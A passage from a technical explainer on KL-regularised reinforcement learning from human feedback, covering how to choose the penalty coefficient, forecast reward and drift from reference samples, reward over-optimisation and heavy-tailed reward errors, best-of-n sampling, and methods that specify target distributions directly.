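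People often choose the coefficient by trying several values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, plots human ratings against the coefficient. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Even at β = 0.02, one point of reward offsets 50 nats, which is only a quarter of a nat per token over a 200-token response. The best range comes from one reward model and one training mixture, which included some of the original pretraining text as a further safeguard, so it is not a recommendation for other projects.

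A fixed β also makes reference models hard to compare. Dymetman points out that if two experiments use the same β but start from models of different strength, their targets have different validity rates, so the results mix the effect of the starting model with the effect of a different target.

The alternative that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks was to fix the KL and let β vary. They had noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. So they chose a KL budget and adjusted β throughout training:

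e_t = (KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_budget) / KL_budget, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

β grows when the policy's KL divergence is above the target and shrinks when it is below. The limit on e_t means that β changes by at most 2% per update, so it needs about 35 updates to double or halve. The KL targets were 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text, on continuations of 24 tokens. The machine-learning library PyTorch implements the same scheme in its *AdaptiveKLController*, which has settings for the starting coefficient, the KL target and how strongly β reacts.

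A KL budget still leads to a target of the same form. Dymetman shows that any distribution with a higher average reward than the target must also have a higher KL from the reference model. The target therefore has the highest average reward possible at its KL, and choosing a budget is an indirect way of choosing β. Under a fixed budget, doubling all the rewards leaves the target unchanged, because β also doubles. Length matters because the KL adds up over tokens. A budget of ten nats permits a large change in style over 24 tokens but only a slight change per token over a 1,000-token answer.

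For yes-or-no rewards, a KL budget can also be larger than any target can reach. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, the target is never more than 2.30 nats from it. With a budget of 3 nats, the controller would keep lowering β, but the target would never reach the budget. A policy can reach 3 nats only by changing the proportions among the passing responses or among the failing ones. If the policy always passes, the remaining 0.7 nats can come only from distorting the reference model's mix of correct answers, which doesn't increase the reward.

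The controller can also react late. In an ablation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO was run with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05. Its reward began to fall partway through training because, according to the paper, the policy had moved so far that the penalty came to dominate the reward. PPO without the penalty reached a higher reward, at a much larger KL. The paper was proposing a rival algorithm, and a controller that pulls a policy back to its budget can be expected to lose some reward. Still, a coefficient that keeps rising late in a run can undo earlier gains.

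Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, traces adaptive β to the original PPO paper of 2017, in which one variant doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target. He reports that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct training code, or use no KL penalty, as in many recipes for reasoning models. The recipe for Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, has no KL penalty. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0.

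When the reward is a yes-or-no check, one can also fix the validity rate and solve for β, which is the approach Dymetman favours. The three approaches behave differently when the reward or the reference model changes. Suppose the reference model passes 10% of the time and all three settings give a target with 90% validity. The table shows the target's validity rate after one change:

| Held fixed | Rewards doubled | New reference model passes 1% | New reference model passes 50% |
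|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.228 | 99.9% | 45% | 99% |
| KL = 1.76 nats | 90% | 53% | Approaches 100%, with KL below 0.69 nats |
| Validity = 90% | 90% | 90%, with KL of 3.82 nats | 90%, with KL of 0.37 nats |

A fixed β keeps the trade-off between reward and KL constant, but it gives the same result only if the reward scale and the reference model also stay the same. A KL budget keeps the drift constant, which is useful for comparing reward models on the same task, but one reward model may produce much more improvement than another at the same KL. A fixed validity rate keeps the share of passing responses constant and lets the drift vary. It is the most meaningful of the three to someone who uses the model, provided that the check measures what they want.

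Solving for β requires an estimate of p, which Dymetman suggests getting by running the check on a batch of samples from the reference model. Moderate errors in the estimate do little harm. If 10 of 100 samples pass but the true rate is 7% or 13%, the resulting β gives a validity rate of 86% or 92% instead of the planned 90%. Hard prompts are more of a problem. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 samples will pass, and then the formula has no usable value of p. For a whole training set, one can estimate p for each prompt and find the single β that brings the average predicted validity rate to the chosen level.

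## Forecasting reward, drift and reward errors before training

For a yes-or-no check, the reference model's pass rate on each prompt is enough to predict how often the target will pass. Samples from the reference model also give a forecast for any other reward. Draw n responses to a prompt, score them, and give each one the weight w = exp(r/β). The target's mean reward is then approximately the weighted average of the scores:

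mean reward ≈ Σ w·r / Σ w.

The plain average of the weights estimates Z. The drift follows from the target formula, which gives log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) = λ·r(y) − log Z for every response. Averaging both sides over the target's responses gives

KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) = λ · (mean reward under the target) − log Z.

In the three-response example at β = 0.5, λ is 2, the mean reward is 0.405 and log Z is 0.559, so the KL is 0.81 − 0.56 = 0.25 nats. At β = 0.25, the mean reward is 0.69 and log Z is 1.66, so the KL is 1.11 nats. Forecasting for another β only requires reweighting the same scored samples.

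The same weights forecast the frequency of any behaviour that someone can recognise in the samples, even if the reward doesn't score it. Suppose the reward ignores bulleted lists, which appear in 10% of the A responses, 10% of the Bs and 60% of the Cs. Lists then appear in 12.5% of responses from the reference model, 21% from the target at β = 0.5 and 36% from the target at β = 0.25.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) propose these estimators of reward and KL in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove that the change in any score's average from the reference model to the target equals the covariance, over the reference model's responses, between that score and w/Z. So a behaviour becomes more common only if it tends to occur in responses with large weights. The estimates converge to the correct values as n grows, provided Z and the corresponding weighted averages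 are finite.

Each prompt has its own target, so the calculation has to treat prompts separately and then average the results. Pooling all the responses would let prompts with high scores dominate. At a small β the weights become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so it helps to subtract the highest score before taking exponentials and correct log Z afterwards.

### How reward and drift grow with the tilt

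Write m for the target's mean reward. Since Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(λr(y)), the derivative of log Z with respect to λ is

Σ π_ref(y) · r(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Z = m.

Differentiating once more gives

dm/dλ = (average of r² under the target) − m² = variance of the reward under the target.

At λ = 2 the variance in the example is 0.144, so raising λ to 2.1 should add about 0.014 to the mean reward. The exact increase is 0.0145. A variance can't be negative, so a stronger tilt never lowers the target's mean measured reward. Once nearly all of the probability is on the top-scoring response, the variance is close to zero and further tilting adds little to the mean.

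The derivative of the KL with respect to λ is m + λ · variance − m, or λ times the variance. The derivative of the mean reward m is the variance itself, so at any point on the curve, reward increases with drift at a rate of 1/λ = β per nat.

For a weak tilt the variance is still close to its value under the reference model, σ². The gain in reward is then about λσ² and the KL about λ²σ²/2, and eliminating λ gives

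gain ≈ σ · √(2 · KL).

In the example, this predicts a gain of 0.093 at β = 1, where the true gain is 0.099. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the variance stays constant as λ grows and the formula is exact. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain has a ceiling proportional to √KL whenever the rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution.

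Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the ceiling with an exact expression, in which the gain equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL between the target and the reference model. In the example at β = 0.5, this gives 0.5 · (0.252 + 0.209) = 0.23, which matches the rise from 0.175 to 0.405. They present this as disproving the √KL rule. That claim seems too strong because the two agree for normally distributed rewards, but the exact expression needs no assumption about the distribution.

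A forecast of drift may also help predict how much the model forgets. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that performance lost on earlier tasks closely tracked the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts (R² = 0.96). For the target, this forward KL is log Z minus λ times the reference model's average reward, so we can estimate it from the same samples. However, they found this relationship in trained models, which may drift in ways that their targets don't.

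### How many samples the forecast needs

When a few responses carry most of the weight, the forecast depends on those few. A common summary is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals n if all the weights are equal and 1 if one response carries everything. With 1,000 samples from the three-response example, the ESS is about 580 at β = 0.5, 170 at β = 0.25 and 53 at β = 0.1. In the last case the forecast rests almost entirely on the 50 or so samples of C.

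A low ESS is a reason to distrust the forecast, but a high ESS does not guarantee that the forecast is accurate. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, with a reward of 2 and a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. A set of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no D, in which case the forecast and the ESS are the same as before. Missing D hardly matters at β = 0.5, where it makes up only 0.3% of the target, but it makes up 5% at β = 0.25 and 98% at β = 0.1. Without D in the samples, the forecast for β = 0.1 would describe a policy that almost always answers C, when the target almost always answers D.

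The KL gives a rough idea of how many samples are enough. It is the average of log(π\*/π_ref) over the target's responses, so a typical response from the target is about e^KL times less likely under the reference model. The number of samples per prompt, n, should therefore be well above e^KL. This is about 22,000 at 10 nats, the KL budget Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful text, and about 485 million at 20 nats.

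Too small a sample also hides the problem, because the estimated KL can never exceed log n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the largest recent test of this kind of forecast, used 8,192 responses per prompt, so none of its KL forecasts could exceed 9.0 nats. An estimate close to log n means that the sample is too small, and the target may be much further from the reference model than the estimate suggests.

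### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the reward model is right about A and B, but C is really worth 0. Perhaps it is a confident answer that happens to be false. The target depends only on the measured reward, so its probabilities are the same as before:

| β | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.18 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.194 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.175 |
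| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.016 |

The measured reward keeps rising as β falls. The true reward rises at first, because probability moves from A to B, then falls as probability moves from both to C. It peaks at 0.200 when β is about 0.38. At β = 0.1 the policy is far worse than the untrained model, even though its measured reward is higher.

As λ grows, the average true reward under the target changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and measured rewards. This is the counterpart of the variance identity. A reward model can therefore agree quite well with people on the reference model's responses and still lower the true reward at larger λ, because the change depends on whether they agree on the responses the target favours.

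This suggests a check that needs no training. A more trusted judge, such as a panel of people, scores the same samples, and the forecast averages those scores using weights from the ordinary reward. This estimates a true-reward column like the one in the table, including its peak. If the judge's time is limited, it is best used on the responses with the largest weights. The check can only find errors on responses that the reference model already produces occasionally. Training may find errors on other responses. Lambert's examples of over-optimised output include repeated text, sudden changes of language and plausible mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers.

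Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap in reward between training on a perfect reward and on a flawed one grows with the size of the errors and with the tilt. They also show, under assumptions they call mild, that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/√n. This favours using several reward models, but averaging can't remove an error they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

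### Over-optimisation laws

The rise and fall in the table is known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxies.

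They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d = √KL, the gold scores fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the curves and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), which is larger for larger proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They extrapolated this forecast from earlier optimisation results and did not derive it from the reward and the reference model alone.

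Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, as the theory predicts, but no better gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the penalty to prevent over-optimisation, though they warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

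The curve for reinforcement learning also fits results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, fits about as well, so the logarithm may have no deep significance.

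Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues now offer one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the training data contain M comparisons, and the policy has a KL budget of K. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The first part is the √KL ceiling again. The second comes from counting: M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and no method can tell the remaining responses apart. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

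If this is right, the KL budget should grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data also helps very slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 22%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They reweighted samples by the exponentiated proxy score, as in the procedure above, and recorded the highest gold reward over a range of tilts. They did the same for best-of-n. The peak gold reward was close to linear in √(log M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across ten settings, including some where a third of the labels were wrong. A line in log M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the slow growth is better established than the square-root form. They trained no policies, so the result concerns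 the target and best-of-n sampling, and it is still unknown whether a real training run peaks in the same place.

There is some evidence that two runs with the same theoretical target and the same measured reward can produce models of different quality. In a reference reset, the current policy replaces the reference model partway through training. If each round reached its target exactly, k rounds at β would end at the target for β/k, since each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with resets matched the measured reward of an ordinary run with the lower β, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Because the target can't explain this difference, the paper looks for an explanation in how the optimisation proceeds.

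### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can exploit the reward substantially even when its KL from the starting model is small, if errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Their construction is simple. Pick a very high score t and let the policy exceed it with probability c/t, while otherwise behaving like the reference model. The mean score rises by about c or more, however large t is. The cost in KL is roughly

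(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(score above t under the reference model)).

Suppose the measured reward of the reference model's responses exceeds t with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail, and let c = 10 and t = 10,000. The policy produces a response this extreme once in 1,000 responses, compared with once in 10¹² for the reference model. This raises the average measured reward by at least 10, for a KL of 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the KL falls to 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same construction at t = 10,000 would give a KL of about 10 nats.

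If the extreme scores are errors and true quality has a light tail, the policy is on average about as good as the reference model. Its score can rise without limit while its quality stays about the same, so even a KL close to zero is no assurance that a gain in reward is real. Kwa and colleagues think it likely that runs with a fixed KL budget would also end with little true improvement, because a policy can gain more reward by making rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of ordinary outputs fall. They support this with a toy model but do not prove it.

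If the reward distribution has a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite at every β, so the implied target doesn't exist. In practice, the estimate of Z doesn't converge, because it jumps whenever a larger sample includes a new extreme score. A model with a limit on response length has a highest possible score, so its reward distribution can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but it can behave as if it were over the range that matters. Capping the reward avoids the problem but may introduce another error if extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades shares.

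Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the target's true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. Independence is the doubtful assumption. They give a case where the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only for mediocre responses. Selecting for very high scores then selects mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the gain in quality vanishes.

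Kwa and colleagues mostly found light tails in two open reward models. Scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but even producing the best of them 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A disaster from heavy tails therefore looks unlikely for those models, although a stronger search might have found worse strings. Heavy tails are also probably not the reason for the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward errors in that work depended on quality, as C's error does in the table above.

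### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is easier to forecast than training because nothing is trained. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning response y is

π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the reference model's probability of a response scoring no higher than y, and F₋(y) is its probability of one scoring strictly lower. In the example with n = 4, response A wins only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. C loses only if it never appears, so it wins with probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19. B gets the other 0.57.

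Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', calculate the KL of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is only an upper bound. For n = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true value in the example is 0.46. The gap can be much larger. With two equally likely responses, the KL can't exceed log 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every response is rare. If none has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. Long free-form answers often meet this condition, unlike short answers from a small set.

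In the example, best-of-4 has a mean measured reward of 0.47 without any training, close to the target's 0.50, which is the highest possible at the same KL. If C is really worth 0, however, best-of-4 has a true reward of 0.29 and the target only 0.20. The same reward error can therefore affect two policies very differently even when their KL from the reference model is equal. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because in their experiments reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score.

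Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted reward against KL for best-of-n, PPO and GRPO on a safety task and a summarisation task, to test how close each method comes to the forecast limit. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit, but the PPO and GRPO checkpoints fell well below it. A forecast from reference samples is therefore best treated as an upper limit on measured reward at a given KL, and a training run will probably get less. Best-of-n has the drawback of needing n responses for every answer, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses per answer.

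### Previewing other coefficients with one trained model

Once a single trained model exists, forecasts can also use it alongside reference samples. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduced blending a trained model's logits with the reference model's to imitate training at β/k. They compared these previews with models retrained at those coefficients.

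Their main test was summarising Reddit posts. They trained one model at β = 0.1 and used it to preview coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Previewing generally gave the same ranking of coefficients as retraining, even where k was above 1 and the blend went beyond the trained model. Both methods showed that 0.1 was too high for this task. On a simpler task with a reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, the previews also reproduced the distribution of lengths.

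This is good evidence for choosing β with previews, which take twice the compute of ordinary generation but avoid a training run for each value. It is weaker evidence about the target, because the preview starts from a model that may have missed its own target, and previews and retrained models could agree because they all miss in a similar way.

Previews also break down when k is too large. In a task where the model had to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding anything, k = 2 reduced invented content, but at k = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. One would expect a reward that penalises additions to encourage copying, so the target at that β may favour it too. The stray characters may instead come from the token-by-token approximation. Only retraining a model at that coefficient would show which of the two faults the preview introduced.

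## Stating a target explicitly instead

If a forecast shows that the implied target isn't a distribution the designer wants, the designer can adjust the reward, the reference model or β and forecast again. Alternatively, the designer can write down the wanted distribution first, then look for a training objective that has it as its optimum.

In principle, a KL-regularised objective can have practically any distribution q as its implied target if the reward is set to β log(q/π_ref). In the three-response example, suppose the designer wants A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each. At β = 0.5, rewards of −0.97, 0.29 and 1.10 give this target. These rewards no longer measure how good a response is, and they have to change whenever the reference model or β does to keep the same target.

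Nobody can list a probability for every possible text, so practical designs specify a few properties of the target and use a formula to determine the rest. The formula gives each response a weight, which is its target probability before normalisation. The weights show how much more likely one response should be than another, but a model still has to learn to generate responses in those proportions.

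### Conditions on averages

Khalifa and colleagues let the designer set conditions on the averages of chosen features. A feature φ gives each text a number, such as 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if it isn't. A hard condition sets the average of such a feature to 1, so every text must have the feature. A moment condition sets an average to some other value, such as 0.5. The designer can combine the two, for example by requiring that every text be about sports and that half of the texts mention a female character.

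Many distributions can meet the same conditions. The target is the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ π_ref), which keeps as much of the reference model as the conditions allow. It has the form

q(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · 1[y] · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …),

where 1[y] is 1 for responses that the conditions permit and 0 for the rest. This looks like the implied target, with the weighted sum of features in place of r/β. The difference lies in what the designer chooses. With an ordinary reward, the designer sets the tilt and the averages follow from it. Here the designer sets the averages, and each feature gets whatever tilt λ produces them.

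In the main experiment, the reference model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Women were the subject of 7.4% of the biographies it generated, and the condition required 50%. For one yes-or-no feature, the formula for a chosen validity rate gives the tilt: λ = log(0.5/0.5) − log(0.074/0.926) = 2.53. The target multiplies the weight of every biography of a woman by 12.5, and its KL from the reference model is 0.65 nats.

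A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman gives the same target when β is about 0.40. The same reward gives 18% women at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 0.1. If a new reference model wrote about women 20% of the time, β = 0.40 would give about 76%. The reward and β together fix a proportion, but the designer has to work out which one. The reward alone can't specify a proportion of half, because there is nothing wrong with any single biography of a man.

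The tilts for several conditions have to be solved for together, since raising the share of scientists may also change the share of women. Khalifa and colleagues reweight samples from the reference model and adjust the tilts until the weighted averages match the conditions. As with a forecast made by reweighting, this is unreliable when the wanted texts are rare. In one of their experiments, the target was biographies of scientists only, half of them women. The reference model wrote about scientists 1.2% of the time, so 10,000 samples would contain about 120 scientists, and about nine of those would be women if sex and profession were independent.

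The trained models moved a long way towards the conditions but did not meet them. With the single condition on women, the share rose from 7.4% to about 36%. In the experiment on scientists, 75% of the biographies were about scientists and 29% about women, the lowest figures of the four experiments that combined a profession with a share of women. Training may not be the only cause of the shortfall, because the search for the tilts stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single condition, that allows a miss of ten percentage points, so the fitted target may itself have been nearer 40% than 50%.

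Writing the conditions down also reveals unintended requirements. Another experiment set a target of 40% scientists, 40% artists, 10% business people and 10% athletes. These shares add up to 100%, so the exact target contains no politicians, doctors or soldiers unless some biographies count towards two professions. Yet more than half of the original biographies fell outside the four groups. The trained model came closest on business and sports, at 10% and 12%, and reached about 32% for art and 20% for science.

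These models wrote without a user's prompt. For an assistant, the designer must also decide whether "half" applies to each prompt or to all prompts together. Applying it to each prompt would make half of the biographies written in reply to "Tell me about Marie Curie" about men, which is clearly wrong. A single tilt shared by all prompts handles this reasonably well, because it multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by the same factor for every prompt, and so has almost no effect where the reference model is already certain.

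Stated proportions are still hard to reach in more recent work. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to match requested shares of different categories, but in some runs a requested category fell to less than 2% of outputs. Supervised training beforehand gave the model some initial coverage of the categories but didn't eliminate the failure.

### The filtered model as a chosen target

If all the conditions are hard, the exponential factor disappears and the target is the filtered model. A designer can specify this target directly instead of approaching it with a small β, so there is no coefficient to tune or tilt to estimate.

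Filtering by a graded score requires a threshold. If responses in the three-response example pass with a reward of at least 0.5, the filtered model gives B 83% and C 17%. Lowering β with the original rewards would move nearly all the probability to C. The filtered model suits a designer who considers both answers good enough and accepts the reference model's preference for B. It is a poor choice if the difference between a reward of 0.5 and a reward of 1 matters.

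Training a model to match such a target is different from training it to maximise the target's weights. Khalifa and colleagues compared the two using the classifier for "very positive" text. One run used the filtered model's weights as an ordinary reward, without a penalty. It produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples, as one would expect if that sentence has the greatest weight. The other run tried to match the same weights, and each sentence appeared only once in its printed samples.

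Across 17 experiments with hard conditions, the models trained to match the target had the best diversity overall, but their average pass rate was still below 100% when training stopped after 30,000 steps. Khalifa and colleagues remark that a perfect pass rate is trivial to reach if diversity doesn't matter, because a model can just repeat one valid sentence.

### Matching the proportions of human preference

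Conditions on averages require someone to name the right proportions. Where people disagree, preference data could supply them. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is then log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than B's. If the reference model is indifferent between the two, the implied target has odds of exp(0.85/β) in favour of A:

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of A |
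|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

The target matches people's preferences only at β = 1, and only because the reference model gives both responses equal probability. If the reference model gave A a probability of 10%, the target at β = 1 would give A 21%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the target practically ignores the minority. They point out that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL penalty with a related measure of divergence doesn't help, because the reference model's leanings still enter the target.

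Their alternative is the preference-matching target,

q(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. This is the share of people who would pick y from all the possible responses, according to the extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options.

Xiao and colleagues then ask which regulariser R, added to the reward, has this target as its optimum. The objective for one prompt is Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), with the probabilities adding up to one. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each probability must have the same value:

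rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = constant.

If the optimum is the preference-matching target, then rᵢ = log πᵢ plus a constant, so R + πR′ must equal −log π plus a constant. Differentiating both sides gives

πR″ + 2R′ = −1/π.

The left side is the second derivative of πR. Integrating twice and dividing by π gives R = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. Neither constant affects the optimum, since C₂/π averages to the same number for every policy. The regulariser is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, and the objective has become

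E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)].

This is also the usual objective at β = 1 with a reference model that gives every string the same probability, which explains why it fails on real text. One of the tested models, OPT-1.3B, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by about 50,000. To keep nonsense from dominating the sum, its reward would have to fall by nearly 11 points per token. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a high value means the text consists of very unlikely tokens. After training on this objective, the model's perplexity was about 2,300, against about 7 after standard RLHF.

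Xiao and colleagues therefore tested a conditional version, which uses the entropy bonus where the reference probability is above a threshold α and the usual KL penalty, with a weight of 1, where it is below. They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with PPO on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and compared the trained model's probability of the first relative to the second with the reward model's predicted share of people preferring the first. The preference-matching divergence is the KL divergence between these two-way splits, averaged over prompts.

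The divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, from 1.16 to 0.68. Here β rescales the reward in both methods. Both headline figures use the best of three thresholds. In the other four combinations of model and β, the best threshold reduced the divergence by 13% to 26%.

The remaining divergence is large. If the reward model predicts that 21% of people prefer a response, a model that gives that response with probability 1 has a divergence of 1.57. The measure also compares the trained model only with the reward model, so it doesn't test whether either matches people's preferences. Although the new term is an entropy bonus, the outputs became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79 in the Llama setting and from 1.85 to 1.71 in the OPT setting.

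The thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 may partly explain this. Hardly any response of 100 tokens has a probability as high as 0.1, so the thresholds presumably apply to single tokens. If so, the weight of a response is exp(r) times the reference probabilities of only its unlikely tokens, which isn't the preference-matching target. An entropy bonus on every likely token also favours long responses, and the average length in the Llama setting rose from 108 to 254 tokens.

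Preference matching in general also requires the reward to be on the scale that the comparisons determine, where a response with a lead of 0.85 is preferred 70% of the time. Rescaling the scores to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, breaks this correspondence, as does an overconfident reward model. The formula also weights each wording separately, so an answer that can be phrased in more ways gets more total probability. If people prefer a suggestion of coffee to any suggestion of tea by 70 to 30, but there are ten ways of phrasing the tea answer and one of phrasing the coffee answer, the target suggests coffee only 19% of the time.

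### Equal probability for every good response

GX-Chen and colleagues start from their condition for a tie between two responses. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), edits the rewards so that every pair of good responses satisfies it. The designer chooses a threshold τ for a good response. For responses to one prompt, each training step then goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of responses from the policy and score them.
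2. Among those with a reward of at least τ, take the one that the reference model finds most likely. This response is the anchor, z.
3. Leave every reward below τ as it is.
4. Replace every reward of at least τ with r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
5. Update the policy in the usual way with the edited rewards.

The edit adds more reward the rarer a good response is under the reference model. Inserting the new rewards into the target formula gives

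q(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) if r(y) < τ, and
q(y) ∝ π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β) if r(y) ≥ τ.

The second line depends on y only through its condition, so all good responses have the same weight. With τ = 0.5 and β = 0.5 in the three-response example, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.5. The reward of C rises from 1 to 1.30, and the target becomes 34% A, 33% B and 33% C. The changes to the rewards are often small. For two correct solutions with reference probabilities of 9% and 1%, adding just 0.0022 to the rarer one's reward at β = 0.001 makes them equally likely in the target.

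In the method's simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They tried several coefficients and random seeds. All but one of the standard runs ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and learned the format just as well.

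A harder test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 conversations with a learned reward, taking an upper percentile of each batch's scores as the threshold. GRPO and RLOO are the standard algorithms used for comparison. A different reward model scored the answers to new prompts, and the "distinct answers" column estimates how many really different answers there were among ten:

| Model | Training reward | Reward on new prompts | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
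|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward on new prompts and 0.25 for distinct answers. The reverse-KL version therefore leads the standard algorithms by about one standard error, and the forward-KL version leads them by about two. The forward-KL version has the better results, but the target formula above doesn't apply to it, because a forward KL penalty has a different optimum. Neither version improved semantic diversity, measured by the distance between numerical representations of the answers.

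The chemistry experiments used a model that writes molecules as strings. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, similarity to known drugs, a limit on hydrogen-bond donors and whether software could find a way to synthesise the molecule. Each run had a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, and its yield was the number of different molecules it found above a score. The comparison was with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for this purpose, over five seeds:

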